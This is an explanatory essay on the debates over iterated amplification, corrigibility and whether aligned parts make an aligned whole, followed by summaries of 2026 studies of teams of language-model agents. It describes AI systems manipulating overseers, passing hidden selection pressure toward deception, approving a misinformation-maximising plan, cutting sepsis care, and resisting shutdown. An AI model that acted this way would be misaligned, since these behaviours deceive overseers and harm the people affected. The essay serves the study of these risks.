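Unlike Christiano, Saunders thought Dai's original case was a failure of intent. In his view, the AI had built a rough model of the user's morals and then searched too hard for an action that scored well on it. The AI could have avoided this without knowing what the user thought about hacking, as long as it knew that pushing a rough model to extremes can lead to results nobody wants. It could have asked the user, or looked for a plan more like one a person would have had in mind.

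Christiano and Saunders could both be right, depending on how the AI chose the hack. If it considered three ordinary ways to make money and wrongly believed that the user would accept all of them, it was just ignorant. If it scored a million plans and chose the hack because its model of the user's morals had a gap there, its method of choosing was also at fault. Dai's example doesn't specify which happened. Developers would have to look inside the system to find out, which makes a guarantee about intent harder to check than one about behaviour.

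Saunders hoped that small pieces could preserve good intentions because developers can train the overseers extensively beforehand. They can spend years teaching overseers about AI safety and writing a manual on how fragments of a task might mislead them. They can also have testers look for questions that cause the overseers to make mistakes. Saunders thought this preparation should be safe because people would do it under normal circumstances.

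The limited set of inputs makes the idea more practical than it sounds. If there are 100 million permitted inputs and each takes a minute, one person working full-time would need about 800 years. A thousand people could finish within a year.

So Saunders asked whether a community of AI researchers, given plenty of time, could train one person and a group of assistants to spot an ambiguity, rather than whether that person could spot it in 15 minutes. He agreed that this seemed hard and might fail, and wanted to test it with experiments like those Ought was planning.

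Dai thought such training would be as hard as writing a program that models people and reliably detects its own errors. He also thought that overseers who followed it would be human transistors again. Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors, but he did not share Dai's suspicion that people would have to write a corrigible core by hand.

Saunders then defended a narrower version, in which the training could cover only how to avoid incorrigible actions and the overseers could use their own judgement for everything else. For example, an untrained assistant might suggest a type of search that tends to produce hostile results, but would know to avoid it after seeing an explanation of the danger. This is a more realistic aim for a manual, since a list of known dangers is much shorter than a complete account of what humans want. But as Dai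 pointed out, it doesn't help anyone notice an ambiguous request. It also protects only against dangers that somebody has already found.

Another commenter worried about the early rounds, when the group would be weak and none of its members would know the context. Many deceptive actions that a person would recognise at once might get past such a group. One participant replied with the example of an AI that punches a human. The AI might have misjudged the importance of many considerations, which nobody can fully prevent. Or it might have given a high score to stopping the human from turning it off. That motive has a specific cause, which the group might be able to trace or forbid in advance.

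The commenter proposed a direct test of Dai's claim. A malicious expert would recommend deceptive actions to an agent in a simulated world, and workers who saw only fragments would have to catch all of them. It was a good test, but nobody planned to run it.

### Would it know when to ask?

Alex Zhu, who posted as zhukeepa, raised a problem that remains even if the system's intentions are perfect. An AI that isn't sure what its user wants can ask before doing anything important, but only if it recognises what is important. Zhu called a system "high-impact calibrated" if it has a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small, of recognising when its user would consider an action high-impact. If ε is 1 per cent and the system faces 1,000 such decisions, it could miss about ten of them, one of which might be catastrophic.

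Zhu doubted that a system very different from a person could learn to recognise important decisions. It would have to generalise from examples to new cases, which he thought required seeing the world as the user does. Such a system could learn to do that only if it was significantly smarter than the user, and then the user would have little reason to trust it.

One of Zhu's examples was a real, extremely awkward friend who took slips of paper on dates and read a clever reply from one when he didn't know how to answer. It is easy to get such a friend to leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what was wrong with them in a way that stops him from making the next mistake of the same type. Zhu feared that an amplified overseer would distort a person's judgement by passing it through a large number of well-meaning assistants like this friend.

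Much the same can happen between ordinary people. If a founder hires a chief executive with a very different feel for the company, the executive may ruin it despite meaning well. Zhu accepted that many jobs are less risky. If an AI misunderstands part of what a programmer wants from a website, the programmer can restore the old version.

Christiano had given Bensinger a list of mistakes that he did not count as alignment failures. An AI might make a binding agreement with a rival, under competitive pressure, that its users eventually regret. It might also risk running simulations that turn out to contain terrible suffering, or give in to someone who threatens to blow up the world. Christiano thought people would face these problems with or without AI. Zhu had thought of all of these as alignment failures, and he expected that an AI trying to do the right thing would, by default, make a mistake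 like these.

Christiano replied that an AI can usually recognise an important decision by "simple arguments about irreversibility and resource consumption." He argued that it takes very little sophistication to see that an agreement restricting all future actions is important, even if working out which binding agreements are good might take a great deal. He thought nearly everything else on his list was just as easy to recognise. He thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was very smart in some ways but implausibly dumb in others, even worse than existing machine learning at predicting what people would consider catastrophic.

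This reply is strong for the binding agreement but weaker for the simulations. An AI that doesn't suspect that simulated beings could suffer sees only a large computation that it can switch off at any time. It might ask permission because the computation is so large, but it wouldn't know to mention the suffering. Irreversibility also covers too many actions. Nobody can unsend an email, and an assistant that checked with its user before every email would be useless. To pick out the few emails that could end a marriage or start a lawsuit, it needs some of the knowledge about people that Dai and Zhu feared it would lack.

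Dai thought a lopsided AI was plausible. Nobody had shown that workers with small inputs could regain every ability, and they might regain some much sooner than others. The system also depends on amplification and machine learning, so it would be weak in any area where either one is weak. Progress since then has partly supported Christiano. Current language models can explain why a permanent agreement or a nuclear launch is serious, but they do so after reading the whole question, which a low-bandwidth worker can't do.

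By the end, the disagreement was mainly about how often such mistakes would happen. Christiano thought subtle, well-meant but catastrophic errors would be quite rare, and a much smaller problem than AI that isn't trying to help at all. Most of the errors he could imagine were things like accidentally starting a nuclear war, and he didn't think learning to generalise like a human would protect against them especially well. He asked Zhu what subtle mistakes Zhu had in mind.

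### The price of a narrower definition

Christiano's definition of alignment gives amplification a more realistic goal because it asks only whether an AI is trying to help. If alignment required avoiding every disaster, it would have to include physics research, since an AI might cause an accident with a high-energy experiment that nobody knew was dangerous. No way of dividing up tasks could guarantee against such an accident. With the narrower goal, Christiano can accept that amplification loses a great deal of tacit knowledge and still hope that it keeps what matters most for recovering from mistakes.

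In return, he promises much less. Christiano does not claim that his approach will produce an AI that never misunderstands its user's commands or never takes a catastrophic action, as Saunders explained in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Christiano's estimates of risk are limited in the same way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gave a figure of 10 per cent but said it left out most of what people normally worry about. It covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI turns out not even to be trying to do so.

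The definition also doesn't completely separate willingness from knowledge. Christiano himself noted in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with a person, it may be meaningless to ask whether the assistant is aligned with them. A worker who sees two words and a pointer is nearly in that position. Even a kind worker can hardly be trying to help a user whose request they have never seen. Any willingness to help that user would have to come from how the workers are arranged, and so from whoever arranged them.

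Even a sincere assistant that sees the whole task needs to know certain things. In a comment on Armstrong's post about the limits of corrigibility, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described corrigibility as wanting to help plus some requirements on ability. For example, the AI should know that it might be wrong about what people value, and that helping people includes helping them understand its real reasoning. These requirements are far easier to write in a manual than a sense of when a sister will be hurt, so they may well survive being split up.

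Christiano suggested a way to test whether an AI is willing to help without first solving the problem of understanding people. A user could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation, then keep asking related questions and look for inconsistencies. Christiano thought there was little middle ground between an AI that is behaving corrigibly and one that is telling elaborate lies. Armstrong replied that an AI can easily mislead people with answers that are all true.

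Christiano was aiming for an AI that could discuss with people the risk that it had misunderstood them, and act reasonably given its limited abilities. When it didn't know how to judge a question of values, it could say so or leave the question to some other process. Dai answered that the AI would still have to know the limits of its own understanding, and that an overseer who had improvised a way of learning people's values, with no theory behind it, might not be able to recognize those limits.

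## Is a system made of aligned parts aligned?

An amplified group may do harm even if every worker in it is trying to help. Yudkowsky thought this was obvious, and Christiano did not dispute it. They disagreed about what else must be true for the workers' good intentions to carry over to the group.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky built his argument on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room with a huge book of rules. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, copying out symbols he doesn't understand, and his replies make perfect sense to Chinese speakers. Searle used the story to argue that a computer following such rules would not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the man doesn't.

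In that case, the man doesn't influence how the room uses its understanding. If someone asks in Chinese what the room would like for dinner, his taste in food doesn't affect the answer.

Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on what a large group would look like before distillation. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps appropriate.

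Yudkowsky argued that an agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands. A clerk who would never help to pay a bribe may unknowingly add up a column of figures that includes one. If a group works out a new way to train neural networks that none of its members can follow, no member can tell whether the group is using it for good or ill. Yudkowsky thought that letting members break the rules whenever they saw fit would achieve nothing, because a member who wants to stop a harmful project still has to know which symbols belong to it.

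The argument shows that nobody can infer such a group's aims from its members' aims, not that the group will do harm. Yudkowsky therefore asked for a narrower assumption, perhaps with extra premises, that is true and is enough to make the whole system aligned.

Searle's man also differs from most of Christiano's workers, who get questions in a language they speak. A commenter who was working with Ought saw this as an advantage of HCH, because it divides a problem into many tasks that a person can understand. People could look through the tree to find where something went wrong, and could pick out the moral questions and test those thoroughly. Such checks help catch a harmful step that looks harmful by itself, but they help much less with one that looks like ordinary addition.

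### Harmless questions and harmful searches

Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts make a good whole. He thought misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" but comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that try many possibilities and keep whatever scores best on some measure. He planned to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them into a more capable system without introducing harmful optimization, and repeat the process.

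Under this plan, the workers don't have to understand everything the group does, as long as no step in the process is searching for something harmful. Some step has to introduce the harm, and a worker's failure to understand the work doesn't do that by itself.

Whether the system is aligned therefore depends mostly on how the agents are combined. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimization together, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far thinking can be broken into parts.

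He also gave an example of how easily workers could make this mistake. One worker asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound helpful, but the description is bound to leave things out, and answering the second question means searching for whatever behavior does best according to that incomplete description.

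Saunders had a similar explanation for the AI that hacked its user's bank. Here, though, no single worker both builds the rough model and runs the search, so it may be that nobody notices the two have been combined.

Christiano concluded that the overseer must not only be sensible but also know which kinds of optimization lead to incorrigible behaviour, and avoid them. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might already be able to do this, but he mainly hoped that researchers would develop a better theory of incorrigibility.

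Selection can also happen unintentionally. Workers pass notes, phrases and methods to one another, and some of these spread further than others. For example, a note that ends "send this to everyone you consult" may spread quickly even if it is useless. Christiano worried that such patterns might become powerful and start to pursue their own goals. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this if developers applied them to groups as well as individuals, but he found the problem "pretty complicated and confusing" and lacked the tools to analyse it.

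Langlois thought the drift towards search was hard to avoid. In a part of his comment on *Prize for probable problems* that did not win a prize, he wrote that it is easy and tempting for a group to ask what an action would lead to, ask how good that outcome would be, and repeat. This fails if H misjudges some outcomes, because the search will tend to find the ones H misjudges. H would therefore need careful rules for using the system. Langlois doubted that anyone could specify those rules formally, or that this would be easier than specifying rules for an ordinary processor and memory.

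Langlois then asked what amplification was for. He argued that if the final agent shares H's values, every earlier version must contain them at least implicitly, and each distillation must preserve them. Developers who could prove that a distillation method preserves values could presumably use a similar method to distil them directly from H. Dai answered that the early versions are meant to learn corrigibility, and that a later one learns the user's values. Langlois replied that his argument applied equally to corrigibility.

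Christiano agreed that developers could skip amplification if they could train a fast, corrigible agent without starting from a more powerful one. He assumed that they couldn't, and that the amplified group would be the more powerful agent they needed.

### Aligned on which tasks?

Armstrong objected to the idea of "preserving alignment". In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), he argued that almost every agent is aligned only under certain conditions. For example, a robot that moves boxes might be aligned as long as it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead. He noted that even people can be led to act against their own interests.

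He wrote A[n] for the model after *n* rounds, T[n] for the tasks it will attempt, and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose from, which he used as a rough measure of its power. He agreed that developers could probably find a process that keeps A[n+1] aligned on the old tasks, T[n], as long as it chooses only from the old policies, P[n].

But people will use A[n+1] for new tasks, and it will have new options. The scheme needs A[n+1] to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which such a process does not guarantee. Suppose A[3] drafts replies to customers, while A[4] can also issue refunds and negotiate contracts. Developers can check that A[4] writes replies as honestly as A[3] did, but they will learn little from this about how it will negotiate.

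Dai replied that each model is supposed to pass on corrigibility, not a set of values. Corrigibility might be easier to learn, and small errors in learning it might do less harm. Dai added that this "may well be a mirage", because learning corrigibility might be as hard and as sensitive to error as learning values.

A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* similarly worried that, because powerful AI is itself an extreme situation, even the first round of amplification might fail to preserve alignment where it matters most, and that this would be hard to test. Christiano answered that he cared about whether a model stayed corrigible in extreme situations. That would require corrigibility to be easy to learn, and training methods that prevent catastrophic failures on unfamiliar inputs. He was less confident about the training methods.

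Armstrong also argued that an agent can't judge a task without its context. Kidnapping a person might be acceptable if the person is an escaped prisoner, and whether to kill a pigeon depends on whether it is one of thousands in a city or the last male passenger pigeon. Even an agent with a harmless errand, such as driving a good person to an important meeting, has to know whether it may run over a pigeon on the way.

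A subagent therefore needs either the whole context or instructions that settle every trade-off it might meet. Armstrong thought giving every subagent the whole context would defeat the purpose of giving them small, safe roles. Writing complete instructions for anything complicated would be as hard as building a fully friendly AI. A driver who sees a pigeon can instead ask the level above. But this works only if the driver realises that the pigeon might matter, and Zhu doubted such systems would have that ability.

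### Stopping at the first answer H likes

Armstrong also worried about a habit that seems merely efficient. H gives several copies of A[n] the same question, perhaps with different information or random seeds, and stops the rest as soon as one produces a plan H likes. The distilled model A[n+1] will then resemble whatever wins H's approval fastest. Armstrong expected that after a few more levels of this, A[n+4] would be extremely good at manipulating H, who would have only corrupted tools for noticing the problem.

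A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen, even without any intent to mislead. Suppose 5 per cent of A[n]'s plans exaggerate their benefits, and H is twice as likely to approve those plans as the others. Among approved plans, the odds of exaggeration double from 1:19 to 2:19. If each new model reproduces the mix of plans that H approved, the share of exaggerated plans rises to about 10, 17, 30 and then 46 per cent over four rounds.

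H could look for corrupted models and discard them. Armstrong pointed out that this favours models that *look* uncorrupted, and that a corrupt model may appear "more saintly than the saints" more easily than an honest one. Any imperfect test creates the same selection pressure if H applies it round after round.

Pressure can also come from a well-meaning human. Armstrong imagined being the H at one level and distrusting whoever would be H later, with more powerful models. He might use his copies of A[n] to work out how to trick the later overseers into making better decisions, and might believe this was morally right. Distillation would then turn these efforts into a model skilled at manipulation.

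He thought developers could easily patch both problems, but it troubled him that he had found them after only a short while. He thought that patching a system until nobody can think of another hole is a disastrous way to make it safe. He was still fairly optimistic that somebody would find a principled solution to this part of his critique. His examples fit Christiano's view that harm comes from optimization pressure, but they also show that people may create such pressure without noticing.

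### When the copies are not exact

Yudkowsky was interested in amplification mainly because it might avoid a basic problem with training by results. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program does this, and train an AI to write programs that pass. It is much harder to check that a program does *only* this, and doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Careful developers therefore have more work to do than careless ones, who can stop after training for X.

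An exact imitation of a person would avoid the problem. A perfect copy of Christiano would not hide a transmitter in a cube solver if Christiano himself would not. Yudkowsky was willing to call some people, including Christiano, reasonably aligned.

But he thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming the original. It is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shūsaku than one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. People are far smarter than pocket calculators, but can't imitate one without pen and paper. An AI that could perfectly imitate a person's thinking for a day would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own, and would probably be smarter than anyone alive. By then, developers would already have an extremely powerful AI that they had no reason to trust, and other dangerous AI might have arrived long before.

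Whether an inexact copy is good enough depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky was content with a copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, but not with one that merely passes for human in conversation, because it could differ from a human in every way its judges can't detect.

Christiano had suggested training about a million varied predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would be honest. Developers would look for cases where the predictors disagreed, see what a real person did, and drop the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much human time this would take. He imagined a group that sends a quadrillion messages, and an attacker who can corrupt its output by tampering with a billion of them. A dishonest predictor has to move only one millionth of its probability onto false messages, so each check against a real person lowers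 its odds by about one part in a million. After a million checks, the odds against it have grown by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. Odds of 1,000 to 1 take about seven million checks, because *e*⁷ is roughly 1,100. Some of the million predictors would be dishonest but do well by luck, so he doubled the figure to 14 million. Each check takes a person a day of thinking, so the total is about 38,000 years.

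Christiano guessed that a handful of checks per bad predictor would be enough, given plausible assumptions, but by then he had become pessimistic about this approach for other reasons. He and Yudkowsky also agreed that speed was important. Yudkowsky could accept a system about 20 times slower than its rivals but not a million times slower, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly fatal.

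Christiano did not expect perfect imitation to be possible. He relied on two other things:

- **Informed oversight.** The amplified group has to be able to tell when the model it is training has chosen an action for the sake of a harmful side effect. To make this possible, the model could share its internal weights with a second model that produces explanations.
- **Worst-case training.** Developers look for situations in which the model is especially likely to behave badly, try to prove that it won't, or learn enough about its internals to see why it won't.

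An imperfect copy might then "mess up all over the place" without ever turning against its user. Christiano said that if either of these proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

The plan works like a proof by induction, in which each trustworthy system helps to produce the next. In a 2017 exchange, Christiano said that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the overseer is never far behind. Buck Shlegeris guessed Yudkowsky would reply that a learner good enough for even the first step may already be powerful enough for harmful optimizers to form inside it, and that somebody less careful would build the stronger AI directly. Christiano answered that the first step needed only an AI much like existing ones, so critics ought to be able to say what such systems could not do.

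### Universality as the missing premise

Informed oversight fails if the model knows something the overseer doesn't. Yudkowsky's Chinese Room argument depends on a similar gap between what a system understands and what the people steering it understand. A group with ascription universality, which Christiano defined in 2019, would not have this gap, so the property is a good candidate for the premise Yudkowsky had asked for.

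The definition compares any computation C, such as a trained neural network, with A[C], a question-answering system that has access to C and is only slightly more powerful. We can find out what A[C] believes by asking it. C may not be able to answer questions, so we instead attribute beliefs to it in any reasonable way. For example, we might treat a chess program as trying to win and infer what it must believe about the rules.

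A[C] should be better informed than C. This can't mean that it is more accurate about everything, because even a silly guess is sometimes right. Christiano therefore defined "better informed" from the point of view of a third party, whose expectations he wrote as 𝔼. If 𝔼¹ stands for the beliefs of A[C] and 𝔼² for those of C, then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² when

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, whatever we learn about what the two systems believe, we still trust A[C]. Suppose we learn that A[C] puts the chance of a bridge collapsing at 2 per cent and C puts it at 30 per cent. If A[C] dominates C, our own estimate should be 2 per cent. If C's figure makes us more worried, we must think that C knows something A[C] doesn't. A system is ascription universal if it dominates every computation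 C in this sense, whichever reasonable way we attribute beliefs to C.

Christiano gave the example of a program that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor, a way for an attacker to take over the computer. If the backdoor really works, A[C] will know about it.

Someone who searches through enough programs may still find one that happens to fool the group. Christiano responded by treating the search as part of C. In Armstrong's example, the group would then have to know that a plan had won because it was persuasive.

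Christiano was cautiously optimistic about the easier cases. If the computation C works by logical deduction, HCH can follow the deductions. If C simulates every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking, HCH has the harder task of working out how the atoms relate to Alice and Bob. But it can test its guesses against what it knows about people. He worried most about opaque computations that "just work", for reasons nobody can find.

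The definition has a problem with low-bandwidth overseers. Restricting what people can see removes some of their knowledge, so a group of such people can't be universal from the point of view of someone who still has that knowledge. We would have to judge the group from an equally limited point of view, and Dai asked why we should trust that point of view. Christiano replied with an example. Suppose you were convinced that, if you knew little chemistry, you would expect an AI to turn out well. The AI might still cause an accident that a chemist would have foreseen, but Christiano thought you should be fairly happy about its safety overall. He agreed that a better definition would not need such an argument.

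Universality also concerns what a group knows, not what it does. A group might be able to describe the backdoor but never be asked about it. Christiano thought none of the practical versions he had listed would be universal without further mechanisms. His definition makes the missing premise much clearer but doesn't show that any real group satisfies it.

### Teams of language models

After the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Christiano argued that Yudkowsky's doubts about imitation looked much weaker than they had in 2018. Language models were inexact imitations of people, but they could do useful work and broadly agreed with people about what one should do. He thought these qualities would probably survive in a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, though he said this was "not clear". A MIRI researcher replied that he had seen little evidence either way, and still doubted that a group of harmless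 reasoners could do really difficult thinking without becoming dangerous as a whole.

Researchers have since compared teams of language-model agents with single agents that run on the same model. The teams resemble ordinary offices more than meta-execution, since each agent can read whole documents.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 tasks in which business success conflicts with ethics. In ten, a simulated consultancy writes a proposal for a client. The researchers based these on real cases in which US federal agencies acted against companies. In the other two, a software team builds either a news recommender or a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

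With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. A grading model scored each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7 using Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

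The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was partly responsible. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did not. Dai and Armstrong had predicted much the same for workers who lack context. Agents who objected had little effect, because the others stopped emailing them. In one run of the recommender task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced system, but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

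A newer model closed most of the gap on two kinds of task and none of it on the third:

| Task | Team's ethics score relative to a single agent, Opus 4.1 | Same comparison, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

These scores also run from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for teamwork. The study therefore shows that good conduct can disappear when a model works in a team, but not that it always does.

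### Who is responsible for the whole?

Several of the same researchers looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models and running most combinations about 30 times.

In their sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents should catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They cannot do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14. A system that stays within the budget must miss at least half of the cases.

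Teams favored saving money more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's system caught 59% of sepsis cases fewer in percentage points than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a news recommender, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

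Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the single agents' average lead across the models from 24 points to 4, which was no longer statistically significant. The explanation was weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

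Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review one another's code, and telling the reviewers to look for safety problems. Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. With both measures, teams made roughly the same choices as single agents on the sepsis task. They came close on the recommender task, except for teams of Opus 4.6 agents, which stayed 8 points behind.

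The two goals conflict by design, so a team that saves money is still following part of its instructions. "Aligned" here means making the same trade-off the model makes when it works alone.

These results support Yudkowsky's claim that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but the failure is milder than the one he described. Each coder ran on a model that could understand the entire sepsis system and usually dealt with the harm when it was in sole charge. The team failed because no coder reviewed the whole system or treated it as its own to change. Adding a safety lead fixes this by having one member view the whole system. That wouldn't work in a Chinese Room Bureaucracy, where the whole is too big for any member to understand.

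### What agents do to one another

A group may also need to cope with a misaligned member. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put misaligned agents into teams playing a four-player version of the cooking game Overcooked. Some said one thing and did another, some took over other players' roles, and some disrupted the team's overall progress. Over 720 episodes, noticing that something was wrong was not enough to protect a team. It mattered more whether a single chat message identified both the problem and the agent causing it. Workers who see only fragments of a task would find it hard to write such a message.

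Agents can also pull one another away from their usual views when none of them is misaligned. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told one agent in a group of 50 what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. Let *m* run from −1, when everyone supports opinion B, to +1, when everyone supports A. Across nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose A closely followed the formula

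P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where *h* is the model's own leaning towards A and β is how strongly it follows the majority.

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, for example, each agent chooses A about 60 per cent of the time when opinion is evenly divided, and the group drifts towards A. But if 90 per cent of the group already supports B, *m* is −0.8 and each agent chooses A only 6 per cent of the time. The group then settles at about 97 per cent for B, even though every member leans towards A.

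Google's Gemma 3 27B was in the range where a group can get stuck like this for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. In one test, 35 agents that always gave the same answer joined a group of 50. The group changed its view and kept the new one after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

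The agents had no work to do, and they only stated opinions rather than taking harmful actions. But the result matters for Christiano's reliability amplification, in which copies discuss proposals and vote. If the copies follow the majority this strongly, a vote may repeat whichever view had more support early.

Group size can also matter. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that meet in pairs and score points for choosing the same word out of two. They used four older language models to make the agents' choices and tested 11 pairs of words. Interaction strengthened some of the models' preferences, reversed others, and created new ones where a model had been neutral. In groups based on GPT-4o, the share of runs that settled on a particular word rose with group size, from 63 per cent to 72, 98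 and 100 per cent. With Meta's Llama 3.1, one preference reversed only in groups of six or more, so a developer who had tested only groups of five would have missed it.

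## Do flaws in human values grow as the system does?

Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai worried that a team of agents could go wrong because of flaws in the overseer's values. Those values may be incomplete, contradictory or easily shifted, and the system will apply them in situations that no human has faced. The team could have this problem even if someone looks after the whole, every copy is honest and careful, the copies don't just follow the majority, nobody attacks the group, and each round of training preserves what the overseer cares about.

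Security amplification, Christiano's plan for making a group harder to attack than its members, addresses attacks that get people to act against their own values. It doesn't settle questions that those values leave open. A doctor who cares about both honesty and kindness may never have decided which matters more. An AI that runs ten thousand hospitals on her behalf has to decide, and its decision will affect far more patients than she will ever meet.

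### The king and his ministers

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong compares the overseer, H, late in the process to a king surrounded by all-seeing ministers. H is working with many copies of a very capable model, A[N], on something of immense importance, such as a way to end death. The problem is far beyond H, so the copies summarise the facts and predict what each policy would do, and H chooses one. If the copies were willing to collude in lying to H, they would control every decision.

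Honest copies could have nearly as much control. Suppose a dam would bring electricity to two million people and flood forty villages. One summary opens with hospitals that no longer lose power, and another with families leaving their grandparents' homes. Both summaries are true, but H may approve the dam after reading one and reject it after reading the other. Armstrong argued that nobody knows how to define an informative summary, as opposed to a merely true one.

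Copies of the same model share its leanings, so a slight preference for building things would bias every summary in the same direction, even if the copies didn't conspire. Armstrong thought there might be no neutral way to inform H, because any way of presenting the facts could change what H wants.

Gaps and contradictions in H's values make this worse. When two values conflict, H has to choose between them, and Armstrong expected that choice to be more or less random unless somebody steered it. A religious fanatic might decide not to value doubt, or H might fail to think of something important at the key moment. If H believes in friendship and love but never says what they involve, the system has to fill in the details, and people may end up with empty rituals instead. New knowledge can also open gaps, as when a machine that can copy people makes it unclear what "I want to stay alive" means.

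Armstrong considered giving the system more modest goals, such as building infrastructure for later use. Developers would then need a way to measure side effects, and the copies of A[N] that write the summaries would also check for them.

His argument is strongest for large decisions that H makes only once. With smaller ones, H can see how earlier advice turned out and learn which summaries to distrust. H could also have copies argue opposite sides, but that would expose only the leanings they don't share.

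### The billionaire's valet

As Dai reminded Armstrong, if each model passes on corrigibility instead of values, it doesn't have to resolve H's contradictions, because it leaves people in charge of resolving them. Dai added that H has to be trying to be corrigible, so the scheme would not work with a religious fanatic as overseer.

Armstrong answered with a story about a valet. An ageing billionaire asks for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't get through them all, so the valet can change the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. An honest valet would bring a fair selection, but it isn't obvious what would be fair, because the valet has to choose which version of the billionaire to obey. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it after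 gentle coaxing. The billionaire may also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but be wrong about what he was like then.

The valet has even more influence if the billionaire decides to give the money to charity and asks what makes a charity good. The valet could talk about administrative costs, animals, or people close to home, all of which fit the billionaire's existing, vague values. Any of these answers would partly shape the billionaire's later values.

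Armstrong concluded that a list of forbidden techniques could never be enough, because an AI that can talk anyone into anything in a pleasant hour-long conversation doesn't need to lie or threaten. People would instead have to judge the result, by comparing the values a person ended up with to the values that person should have ended up with. The AI would then have to do almost all the work of establishing what human values are. He thought weaker kinds of corrigibility could still help while researchers worked on that larger problem.

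Rohin Shah replied that whether the valet is manipulating the billionaire depends on the valet's motive. It is manipulation if he stresses administrative costs because they make charities easier for him to compare, but not if he does so because the billionaire is frugal. Even then, he would ideally list the arguments that might work and ask which kind the billionaire wants to hear. Looking at motive is a good way to detect bad intentions, but two well-meaning valets could still lead the same billionaire to different charities.

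### Humans as part of the safety problem

In two posts in December 2018, Dai extended the argument from amplification to AI safety in general. He described human safety problems, in which human judgement or values fail under manipulation or unfamiliar conditions. Machine learning systems were already known to fail in these ways. An image classifier trained on daytime photographs may do badly at night, and an attacker can make it misread a picture by changing a few pixels. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page, quotes a description of a person as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

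Dai concluded that designers should not assume humans are safe and then try to prove, step by step, that each stronger system trained by those humans is also safe. This conclusion bears directly on Christiano's plan.

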